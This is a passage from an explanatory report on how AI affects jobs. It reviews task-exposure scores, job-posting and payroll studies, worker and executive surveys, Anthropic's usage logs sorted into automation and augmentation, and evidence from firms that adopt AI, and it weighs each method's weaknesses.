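The human ratings gave interpreters and translators an α of 76.5% and a β of 82.4%. These figures fit an occupation with 17 equally weighted tasks, of which 13 are E1, two are E2 and two are E0:

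α = 13/17 ≈ 0.765

β = (13 + 0.5 × 2)/17 ≈ 0.824

ζ = (13 + 2)/17 ≈ 0.882

In some of their results, Eloundou and colleagues give double weight to tasks that O*NET calls "core". If seven of the 17 tasks were core, including both E0 tasks but neither E2 task, the weights would total 24 and β would fall to (18 + 0.5 × 2)/24, or about 0.79. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) applies the same halving test to the tasks in individual job postings and gives double weight to tasks that need specialised skills.

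By the β measure, 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Eloundou and colleagues say explicitly that exposure does not distinguish between technology that augments labour and technology that displaces it, so the second figure does not mean that 19% of jobs are at risk. For example, an allergist's task of prescribing medication is rated E2, but the explanation for the rating adds that a person must still make the final decision.

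The halving test can also rank occupations in the wrong order. If AI saved 40% of the time on every task in a job, the job's score would be zero. If it saved 50% on half the tasks and nothing on the rest, the score would be 0.5, although the worker would save only 25% of the time (assuming all tasks take equally long).

### Job postings before and after ChatGPT

In *Displacement or Complementarity?*, Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan (2025) tried to separate jobs that AI would automate from jobs it would augment. They used ChatGPT to rate how far generative AI could automate each of more than 19,000 tasks in over 900 occupations. Occupations full of structured, repetitive tasks that AI can do get a high automation score, while those that combine such tasks with others that still need a person get a high augmentation score.

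The researchers then looked at job postings from 2019 to March 2025, which cover nearly all American vacancies. Asia Business Daily's *Will My Job Be Replaced?* traces the data to the analytics company Lightcast. SUFE's *Enhance or Eliminate?* (2026), a reprint of a Harvard Business School article, reports that after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, postings fell by 13% for automation-prone occupations and rose by 20% for augmentation-prone ones. Postings for automation-prone jobs also listed 7% fewer skills. Microbiologists, financial analysts and clinical neuropsychologists have high augmentation scores. TechTarget's *Is AI replacing jobs?* reports that medical transcriptionists rank high for automation and that software testers have one of the lowest augmentation scores.

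The gap is large. Two groups that each had 100 postings before ChatGPT would have 87 and 120 afterwards. The scores also come from task descriptions rather than the postings, so the labels avoid the circularity of Chen and Wang's patent labels. But postings don't directly measure employment, and an employer may advertise less because fewer of its staff leave. Interest rates were rising quickly when ChatGPT appeared, and many technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The largest reductions in postings were in technology and finance. ChatGPT may also have learned from its training text which occupations people already thought AI was threatening.

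"Augmentation" has an unusual meaning in this study. A financial analyst's job can count as augmentation-prone even if AI takes over half of its tasks completely, because the analyst still has the other half to do. This definition fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that occupations do better when their exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found the same pattern for AI within firms. But under this definition, a job can have a high augmentation score even if the developer set out to automate every task it could.

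### What users want and what Copilot does

In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues scored occupations by what people did with an AI system. The researchers, all at Microsoft, analysed 200,000 US conversations with the company's free chatbot, Bing Copilot, from January to September 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to match each conversation with O*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", which are broader than tasks and apply across occupations.

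The researchers matched each conversation to work activities twice, once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the AI did. When someone asks for help with a faulty computer, the user's goal is to resolve a computer problem, while the AI's action is to advise someone on using technology. When someone asks for a spellcheck, both the goal and the action are editing. In 40% of conversations, the two lists had no activities in common.

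An occupation's "AI applicability score" adds up the results for its activities:

score = sum of (*w* × *c* × *s*)

Here *w* is the activity's importance to the occupation, *c* is the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the user's task, and *s* is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. An activity with an importance of 0.2, a completion rate of 0.9 and a scope of 0.5 adds 0.09. Activities that make up less than 0.05% of use add nothing. The researchers calculate one score from user goals and another from AI actions, and usually average them.

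Tomlinson and colleagues expect workers to delegate more in occupations where the AI-action score is relatively high, such as those in media and financial operations. AI is more likely to assist in food preparation, where the user-goal score is relatively high. The researchers say it "would be a mistake" to read these differences as a forecast of which jobs AI will automate and which it will augment, and point to bank tellers and cash machines as an example.

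Another reason for caution is that many people who use a free chatbot are not doing the job that the AI's action resembles. If a shopper asks Copilot about a product, the answer can count towards the score of customer service representatives. The representatives could still lose work this way, even if their employer never buys an AI product.

The Microsoft scores broadly agree with the 2023 scores of Eloundou and colleagues (the correlation is 0.73). The 2023 scores tended to be higher in better-paid occupations, but the Microsoft scores have almost no relationship with pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses the Microsoft scores in its own AI exposure categories.

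### What workers want AI to do

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 about 844 tasks that people do on computers. Workers first considered whether they enjoyed a task and whether they feared for their jobs, and then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do the task completely. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well AI agents could already do each task.

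Workers' average rating of their desire for automation was above the midpoint of 3 for 46.1% of tasks, but for only 17.1% of tasks in arts, design and media. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers' ratings correlated only weakly (0.17) with ratings of what AI could do.

The survey also introduced the Human Agency Scale, which describes how much a person needs to be involved in a task.

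| Level | How the person and the AI share the task |
|---|---|
| H1 | The AI does it alone |
| H2 | The AI needs a little human input to do it best |
| H3 | They are equal partners and do it better together than either would alone |
| H4 | The AI needs human input to succeed |
| H5 | The AI can't function without continuous human involvement |

Shao and colleagues treat H1 and H2 as suited to automation and the other levels as suited to augmentation. Workers most often chose H3 in 47 of the 104 occupations. They chose a higher level than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, and the two groups agreed on only 26.9%. The experts put 16 occupations mostly at H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents.

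Shao and colleagues interpret the workers' answers as a desire for more human agency. However, the survey asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", not how much the worker would like. Someone who chose H4 may have doubted that the AI could do the task well with less human help. This is plausible because 28% of workers expressed worries or negative feelings about using AI, and their most common concern was a lack of trust in its accuracy or reliability, ahead of losing their jobs.

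The researchers also used a language model to match startups funded by Y Combinator with the surveyed tasks. They found that 41.0% of the matches were with tasks that workers did not much want to automate, and called this a critical mismatch. But about 54% of tasks did not score above the midpoint, so if the researchers used that as the cutoff, startups choosing tasks at random would have matched with such tasks more than 41% of the time. The average number of startups per task also did not differ significantly between tasks workers wanted to automate and those they didn't. The evidence suggests that startups pay little attention to workers' wishes, but not that they work against them. Chatbot use doesn't follow those wishes closely either, since the ten occupations keenest on automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use of Anthropic's Claude.

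### Scores against employment from 2019 to 2024

In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared two sets of scores with changes in employment. One set is Microsoft's, and the other is from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who in 2017 estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations and put 47% of American jobs at high risk. The comparison covers 70 of the 80 occupations that the Microsoft researchers listed as scoring highest and lowest.

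Between 2019 and 2024, total employment rose by 4% in occupations with high Microsoft scores and fell by 1% in those with low scores. Average pay rose by 22% in the high-scoring group and 25% in the low-scoring group, roughly in line with consumer prices. The table shows how many occupations shrank and the average change, with each occupation weighted equally.

| Group | Occupations | Number that shrank | Average change in employment |
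|---|---|---|---|
| High Microsoft score | 36 | 22 (61%) | about 0% |
| Low Microsoft score | 34 | 18 (53%) | −2% |
| High Frey–Osborne risk | 36 | 21 (58%) | −3% |
| Moderate Frey–Osborne risk | 18 | 11 (61%) | −6% |
| Low Frey–Osborne risk | 16 | 8 (50%) | +8% |

Of the 70 occupations, 40 shrank, so guessing "shrank" every time would have given 40 correct answers. Guessing that the occupations with high Microsoft scores shrank and the others did not would have given only 38 (22 + 16). The same rule applied to occupations at high or moderate Frey–Osborne risk would have given 40 (32 + 8), no better than ignoring the scores.

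Individual occupations varied a lot around these averages. Fashion and other models, whom Frey and Osborne considered almost certain to be replaced, grew in number by 131%. Without them, the average for the high-risk group would be about −6%. Interpreters and translators have the highest Microsoft score of the 70 occupations, at 0.49. Their number fell by 9%, and their pay rose by 14%, less than prices did. Historians scored almost as high, at 0.48, but their number rose by 3%.

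This is not a fair test of whether AI cuts jobs, and Broady and colleagues do not claim to show what caused the changes. The period includes the pandemic, and more than half of it came before ChatGPT. The Microsoft scores come from conversations in 2024, so they could not have served as a forecast in 2019. In the final year, employment fell by about 0.5% in the high-scoring occupations and rose by 2.4% in the low-scoring ones, but one year is too little to establish a trend.

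The contrast with the Harvard study may be partly due to how the scores group occupations. Telemarketers (0.40) and management analysts (0.35) both have high Microsoft scores, yet the number of telemarketers fell by 51% while the number of management analysts rose by 26%. A score that also accounted for the work AI can't do might have separated them.

### Ageing scores and machine raters

Exposure scores go out of date as models improve. Eloundou and colleagues told their raters to imagine a model that could take in only 2,000 words and had no information from the past year unless someone supplied it. The raters labelled a task E2 if the model would need extra software to read longer documents or look up recent facts, both of which AI assistants now do routinely. If new raters moved the interpreters' two E2 tasks to E1, β would rise from 82% to 88% even if the interpreters' work stayed the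 same.

Scores based on use change too. Over the nine months of Microsoft's data, the number of user goals that made up three quarters of use rose from 20 to 28, which raised the scores. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that models have improved dramatically since then, and that AI agents are a particularly important advance. A score may also leave out the technology that matters most to an occupation. The Harvard study considered only generative AI, and TechTarget notes that taxi drivers are among its least exposed workers, although self-driving taxis already operate in several American cities.

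The rater is often a language model, and agreement between raters can look better than it is. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was E1. But each gave that rating to only about 15% of tasks, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15). The correlation between their ratings was 0.22. By the broadest measure, ζ, 86 occupations were fully exposed according to GPT-4's ratings, compared with 15 according to the human ratings.

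Using several models doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because they may make the same mistakes, as Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) point out in *Global Automation Atlas*. They had a language model classify the same 18,797 tasks in each of 124 economies. The share of tasks that automation could feasibly affect ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. The model labelled roughly half of the exposed tasks as suited to both substitution and augmentation, with neither clearly more typical, so workers who do those tasks can't tell from the label which to expect.

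### How tasks depend on each other

A list of tasks does not show how they depend on each other. Suppose a support representative spends ten minutes reading a customer's history, ten minutes deciding what to do and ten minutes writing a reply. AI halves the time for reading and writing, so two of the three tasks count as exposed and the job gets an exposure score of 67%. But the representative now knows the case less well and needs eight extra minutes to check the AI's summary and draft. The whole case takes 28 minutes instead of 30, a saving of 7%.

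The employer may instead save more time than the separate ratings indicate if an AI agent handles the whole case, because nobody then needs to read a summary or pass the case to a colleague. Tomlinson and colleagues call what connects tasks "glue" and say that it contributes to the value of work. Eloundou and colleagues concede that their analysis would be largely invalid if lists of tasks do not properly represent how people do most of the work in an occupation.

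## How one AI product is used both ways

Anthropic sells the same family of AI models, Claude, to people who chat with it and to companies that build it into their own software. Its usage logs are records of real exchanges, sorted by task and by how much the user delegates. With these logs, unlike with exposure scores, researchers can compare how different customers use the same developer's models. Anthropic has published summaries of the logs since 2025 as the Anthropic Economic Index.

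### Five patterns of use

Anthropic takes a random sample of conversations and has Claude match each one to a task in O*NET and to one of five patterns of use. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) counts two of the patterns as automation and three as augmentation. Anthropic's researchers see totals for groups of conversations, not what any one person wrote. The examples in the table are invented.

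| Pattern | Counted as | How a support representative might use Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Has it translate the refund policy into French |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Has it answer a complaint, then tells it to make the answer shorter |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Works through several drafts of a difficult reply with it |
| Validation | Augmentation | Writes a reply and has it look for mistakes |
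| Learning | Augmentation | Asks it how the refund rules work |

Feedback loops and task iteration are hard to tell apart. Anthropic's example of a feedback loop is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Someone who asked for five such changes would arguably be writing the email with Claude, which is task iteration. The patterns also describe how the user works, not whose work Claude takes over. Asking Claude to check a reply counts as augmentation even if the support centre used to pay a senior colleague to check it.

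### Chat and business use in 2025

In August 2025, Appel and colleagues compared a million conversations on the Claude.ai chat product with a million exchanges through Anthropic's application programming interface (API), which lets a company's software send requests to Claude. Automation made up 77% of the API traffic and augmentation 12%, and the rest fit neither category. In chat the two were almost equal, with automation slightly ahead at 49%.

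Businesses use Claude for different tasks than chat users do. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 44% of API traffic and 36% of chat, while education made up about 4% and 12%. But this can't explain most of the gap in automation, because the gap also appears within individual tasks. Automation was more common than augmentation in 97% of tasks in the API traffic, compared with 47% in chat.

The 97% is probably somewhat too high. The researchers counted a pattern as zero when it was so rare for a task that publishing its share might compromise users' privacy. This makes the task look more one-sided than it was. Each API record is also a single request and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so some joint work may look like delegation.

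A support centre could contribute to both sets of figures. If a representative pastes a complaint into Claude.ai and discusses how to answer it, Anthropic records augmentation. If the centre's software sends every complaint to the same model and posts the answers, Anthropic records automation. The log would look much the same if a representative approved each answer before it was posted, because Anthropic can't see what the centre does with Claude's output.

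### How delegation has changed

The share of directive conversations in chat rose from 27% in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025. Appel and colleagues suggest that models had become better at getting things right the first time, or that users had learned to trust them. If better models are taking over more tasks, people who do those tasks are at greater risk, but if users are learning to delegate well, those who learn fastest may be worth more to employers.

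Later reports do not show a steady move towards delegation. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) published data from the previous November. Augmentation made up 52% of use on Claude's website, down from 57% a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*. It had been below 49% in August, so it had partly recovered by November. In data from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation had again risen slightly in chat and that automation had fallen sharply in API traffic.

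Part of this recovery may come from programmers' shift from chat to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software and sends its requests through the API. Suppose users delegate 50 of 100 chat conversations, then move 10 of those 50 to Claude Code. The delegated share of chat falls to 40 out of 90, or 44%, although nobody is delegating less. The fall in API automation is also hard to interpret, because Claude Code splits a job into many small requests. Augmentation in the API rose only slightly, so many of the requests that no longer counted as automation probably fitted neither group.

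For its newest report, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) had Claude rate how much it was left to decide for itself in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and in Cowork, a newer agent product. About two thirds of the difference arose because users delegated more to Claude Code when doing the same kinds of work. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

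Among conversations that used Sonnet, a mid-range model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher, so the difference isn't only due to Claude Code users choosing Anthropic's most capable models more often.

### What the logs mean for stated goals

Anthropic could truthfully call Claude a collaborator when people discuss their drafts with it, and a replacement for labour when companies send it thousands of complaints a day. A single statement of Claude's purpose cannot predict both uses. How Claude is used also depends on the customer. Appel and colleagues found that people delegate less to Claude in countries where they use it more, even after adjusting for the mix of tasks. People who signed up at least six months earlier also work with Claude more iteratively than newer users.

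This does not prove that the channel causes the delegation. A company that wants to automate its replies will choose the API because chat is unsuitable for that, and someone who wants a single finished article may open Claude Code for the same reason. Anthropic also designs these products, so it has some influence over how people use them. A statement about one product, such as Claude Code, could therefore be a better predictor than one about the whole company.

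Delegating a task is also different from losing a job. In February 2026, 42% of conversations on Claude.ai were personal and 12% were coursework, so fewer than half were about work. In a survey that Anthropic linked to the logs of about 9,700 users, those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They may be right, or people who already like AI may delegate more. Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%.

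Outsiders can download Anthropic's totals but can't read the conversations to check the labels. The labels also depend on which model assigns them. The 49% automation share for August 2025 came from a newer Claude model than Anthropic had used before. Repeating the analysis with the older model gave 45%, which might not have put automation ahead of augmentation. Axios notes that Anthropic has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary, although the 52% augmentation figure it published is not simply marketing, given that its chief executive warns of mass job losses.

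Some evidence on jobs comes from Anthropic itself. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its use of AI agents grows. Anthropic's interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, covered in the next section, also point to reduced hiring and few layoffs.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

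The most direct evidence on whether these patterns of use predict employment comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores and divided them into fifths.

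They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). Older workers had no comparable gap.

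Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, as did workers elsewhere. Base pay changed little, although the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the figures monthly, shows that customer service representatives follow the general pattern, with employment falling for those up to age 30 and growing for older ones.

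The gap has widened since the researchers first reported it in August 2025. In the data to July 2025 it was 15%, by the same measure as the 19%. Earlier versions of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* emphasised a different figure, which adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole. That figure was 13% at first and 16% in the November 2025 version, so neither is directly comparable with the 19%.

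### Automating and augmenting use

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used the Anthropic Economic Index to separate occupations by how people used Claude for their tasks. They estimated the effects of automating, augmenting and total use together, so that the effect of heavy use overall would not be mistaken for an effect of automation. The table shows the change in employment associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind of use, based on the Index's March 2025 release.

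| Age | More automating use | More augmenting use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% (could be zero) |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% (could be zero) |
| 41–49 | −0.8% (could be zero) | +2.4% |
| 50 and over | −0.6% (could be zero) | +1.5% (weak evidence) |

The March release covers only the chat product. Using three later releases that include API traffic, the researchers estimated an 8.4% fall for the youngest group. They again found gains from augmenting use only among workers over 40. A young person choosing an occupation would therefore have learned something from its automation share but almost nothing from its augmentation share.

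The gains for older workers seem to contradict Kogan and colleagues, who found that labour-augmenting patents hurt older workers most. But Kogan and colleagues followed the earnings of people already in an occupation, while the payroll study counts how many people of a given age work in it. Those earnings can fall even as the count rises. The technologies also differ, since the patents predate ChatGPT.

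The researchers measured employment from November 2022, but the usage data come from 2025 and 2026, so the payroll result is not a successful forecast. Another weakness, which the Index shares with Microsoft's scores, is that the people using the chatbot may not do the jobs their conversations resemble. The result is still the closest thing available to a test of whether use predicts jobs, and it suggests that what customers delegate is a better guide than what the developer promised.

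### Interest rates, technology firms and timing

Rising interest rates and the slump in technology hiring might explain the fall in employment among young workers, as they might part of the fall in job postings in the Harvard study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, or 17.8 after adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates. The reply is good but incomplete, because the sensitivity measure comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

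The technology slump does not explain much of the gap either. The gap barely changes if the researchers leave out all computer occupations, and shrinks only slightly if they leave out technology firms. It also persists after they adjust for how easily people can do a job from home. However, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online career profiles and job postings, found that remote work explained much of the apparent effect of AI.

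Timing is a harder problem. Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that unemployment risk for workers exposed to AI began to rise before ChatGPT existed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly accepted this in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). After they adjusted for changes at each firm, the decline in employment among exposed young workers became statistically significant only in 2024, and they attributed the earlier decline at least partly to other causes.

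In their August revision, they also argue that the end of the pandemic boom can't explain the whole fall in young employment. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the pandemic gain, and that reversal was complete by November 2022. The other 17 took exposed occupations well below their 2018 and 2019 level, where a simple return to normal should have stopped. Something else must have continued to push young employment down, but it need not have been AI alone.

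Adjusting for education weakens the result most. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and the pandemic disrupted the schooling of people now in their early twenties. When the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap falls to 9 points. In their alternative sample of firms, it falls from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. They argue that the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books and courses. If so, the true figure is closer to 18. But if graduates' job prospects worsened for reasons unrelated to AI, it is closer to 9, or lower. The comparison of automating and augmenting use has the same weakness because it does not adjust for education.

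In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the August revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that interest rates, education and remote work would not obviously harm young people specifically where Claude automates tasks. They also concede that, since they changed how they process the data, the estimates that adjust for each firm's hiring depend more on the exact method. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

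### National surveys and unemployment claims

ADP's clients are not representative of the American economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13.2 percentage points for young workers in the payroll data, but only 2.2 points, and possibly zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The results are similar for professional, information and financial services (23.1 and 21.3 points). They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did better than others in the survey. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which may account for some of the difference.

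Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the monthly Current Population Survey, a smaller government survey, too noisy to measure small groups of young workers. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a later result from the same survey that is compatible in size with the payroll gap, though the definitions and dates differ.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite several studies that found no widespread fall in employment in exposed jobs, which agrees with their own first finding. One is a 2025 study by Martha Gimbel and three co-authors for the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre often on the other side of this debate. Workers aged 22 to 25 held about 7.4% of the jobs in the payroll sample in 2022, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% removes only about 0.5% of all jobs (0.074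 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.005), which could easily go unnoticed in economy-wide figures.

TechInformed reports that California's AI-Unemployment Tracker also found no statewide jump in unemployment claims from highly exposed occupations through May 2026. The share of claims from exposed workers was not meaningfully higher than before the pandemic. This is evidence against mass layoffs, but it is little help in judging whether hiring has fallen, because people who have never had a job generally can't claim unemployment benefits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, cite a 2026 study of the California claims by Benjamin Hyman and co-authors as suggestive evidence that exposed workers with college degrees were losing their jobs at higher rates.

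## What happens to employment at firms that adopt AI

Payroll records show how many people an employer pays, but not whether it uses AI. Researchers therefore have to identify adopters by asking managers or by looking for signs of AI use in spending records, career profiles and job advertisements. Most managers say AI hasn't changed their total number of employees. AI could still be replacing a good deal of labour at their firms, because an employer that needs fewer people can often respond by not hiring.

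### Tasks and jobs in the Census survey

The US Census Bureau runs the largest of these surveys. *The Impact of AI on the Workforce* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) analyses replies that about 164,500 businesses gave between December 2023 and February 2024. The table covers businesses that used AI or expected to.

| | Past six months | Next six months (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| AI did tasks that employees used to do | 26.6% | 34.4% |
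| AI raised total employment | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| AI lowered total employment | 2.6% | 6.1% |
| AI did not change total employment | 94.6% | 87.4% |

About nine in ten businesses that replaced tasks with AI did not cut jobs, even if every business that cut jobs had also replaced tasks (1 − 2.6/26.6 ≈ 0.90). About 85% of the businesses that replaced tasks said AI had taken over a small number, and only 2.4% said a large number.

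These percentages give every firm equal weight, whatever its size, and don't distinguish the loss of one job from the loss of 5,000. Bonney and colleagues therefore also weighted the answers by employment. Firms where AI had changed headcount accounted for only 2.8% of employment in AI-using businesses. But firms with 37% of that employment didn't know whether AI had replaced any tasks. In a large company, the person who fills in the form may not know what each department does with AI.

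When the bureau asked detailed questions again two years later, about 117,000 businesses answered, roughly a tenth of those asked (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). By then 18% of firms used AI. Two thirds of those firms said they used it only to augment tasks, and only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment. Among firms that had replaced tasks, the share that had replaced only a small number fell from 85% to 71%, so firms that replace tasks with AI seem to be replacing more of them.

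The two surveys are not strictly comparable. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and it then began asking about AI used in any business function, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The new wording also covers firms that use AI only to draft emails, and such firms are unlikely to cut jobs because of it.

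How far AI had spread within a firm is a more useful predictor of job cuts. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that used AI in more of their functions, such as sales or IT, and invested more in it were more likely to report lower employment. Once the researchers accounted for this, they found no significant link between workers' own use of AI in their tasks and cuts. This fits the pattern in the Claude logs, where employees who chat with a model delegate less than companies that build it into their systems. Firms that used AI more broadly also tended to do better commercially, so business failure alone does not explain the cuts.

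### What executives report and expect

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked with the American, British and German central banks and with Macquarie University in Australia. Participants in the American and British panels are unpaid, and recruiters telephone them to confirm who they are. Both practices guard against impostors, who can make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of specialised groups.

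More than 90% of the executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee. Over the next three years, they expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% on average, which would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. They also expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, so extra sales would make up for only a little over half of the labour saved. In the earlier example of a company that answers queries, this is the top row of the table, where clients don't buy enough extra to keep everyone employed.

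American employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. They may know more than executives about the work, though they know less about hiring plans. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 financial executives in the United States near the end of 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. The executives' answers imply that AI would remove 501,836 jobs in 2026, less than 0.4% of the total. Finance and high-skill services would account for about three quarters of these. Firms with at least 500 employees expected to shrink by 0.7% on average, while smaller firms expected slight growth.

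The figure of 501,836 is less exact than it looks. Executives chose from ranges, such as a decrease of 1% to 5%, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range, so they recorded planned cuts of 1% and 5% alike as 3%. Even without this problem, the margin of error runs from about 262,000 to 741,000 jobs.

When the researchers asked which roles and responsibilities AI would replace, 44% of companies named at least some, 50% said none and 6% were unsure. The executives expected routine clerical work to shrink by more than two percentage points as a share of their workforce by 2028, mostly at large firms, and skilled technical work to grow, mostly at small ones. A clerk whose job disappears at a large insurer may therefore find that the new jobs require different skills and are at other companies.

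Forecasts like these may be too high. In the 2023–24 Census survey, 6.1% of businesses that expected to use AI thought it would lower their employment within six months, yet two years later only 2% of firms reported a decrease. But executives decide how many people to hire, so their forecasts of a smaller workforce are partly plans.

### Why growing firms adopt more AI

Employment looks better in records of what firms did than in the executives' forecasts. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked the spending of 21,559 American firms to their employees' online career profiles. The spending data come from Ramp, which processes companies' card payments and bills, and the career data come from Revelio Labs. The researchers counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, and grouped adopters by their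 AI spending per employee in those months.

Over the two years after adopting AI, the heaviest-spending third of adopters had 10.2% more employees, and 12.0% more entry-level employees, than similar firms that had not yet adopted it. The other two thirds of adopters showed no detectable change.

Kharazian and colleagues say these results counter predictions of broad job loss. However, the adopters were larger, more technical and faster-growing before they bought AI. A growing firm has money to spend, new staff to equip and fewer settled routines to disrupt. Learning to use AI also has a fixed cost, which is easier to justify for a firm that expects more work next year.

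To limit this problem, the researchers compared adopters with later adopters in the same spending group and adjusted for sector. This removes lasting differences between firms, but not differences in timing. Suppose a startup raises $10 million in March, subscribes to several AI tools in April and hires 15 people by December. A similar startup does the same a year later. During the year between, the first startup appears to have grown because of AI, although both hired when the money arrived.

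All three researchers work for the companies that supplied the data. Ramp's customers pay their AI suppliers through its systems, so Ramp benefits if heavy spending on AI looks like a sign of success. The result may still be right, but outsiders can't check it without the companies' private records.

Hampole and colleagues looked for a reason to adopt AI that was unrelated to a firm's growth prospects. They used companies' tendency to recruit from the same universities year after year. If one bank hires mainly from Boston University, and the university starts producing more AI graduates, the bank can adopt AI more cheaply than a rival that recruits elsewhere, whether or not it was about to grow.

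Adoption that arose in this way still increased revenue, profits and employment, and the estimates were about 30% larger than those from a simple comparison. The researchers attribute the difference to the many large, profitable firms among the adopters in their data, since such firms normally grow more slowly than small ones. Selection can therefore make AI look better or worse for jobs, depending on which firms are in the data.

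Not every occupation benefited from the firm's growth. If an occupation's tasks were one standard deviation more exposed to the AI the firm had adopted, its share of employment there fell by about 14.5% over five years. Hampole and colleagues give a customer-service chatbot as an example of AI that affects most of the tasks in a job, which leaves workers few other tasks to switch to.

Across all firms, the share of employment in highly exposed jobs nevertheless rose slightly, because these jobs were more common at firms that adopted AI and grew. The share in food preparation and serving fell, although these jobs had little exposure to AI, because their employers were less likely to adopt it and grew more slowly. A developer could therefore cite rising employment at its customers even if its product was reducing employment in the occupation it was built for. These data end in 2023 and largely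 predate generative AI.

Yotzov and colleagues cite an estimate by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment in Denmark up to 2024, for individual workers or for whole workplaces. This result tempers the American growth figures, but it covers chatbots and provides little evidence about agents that settle a customer's case without an employee.

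### Freelancers and junior staff

Firms can cut freelancers before they cut their own staff. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used Ramp's data to study firms that had hired people through online marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, in early 2022. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of these firms' spending that went to the marketplaces fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none in the same quarter of 2025.

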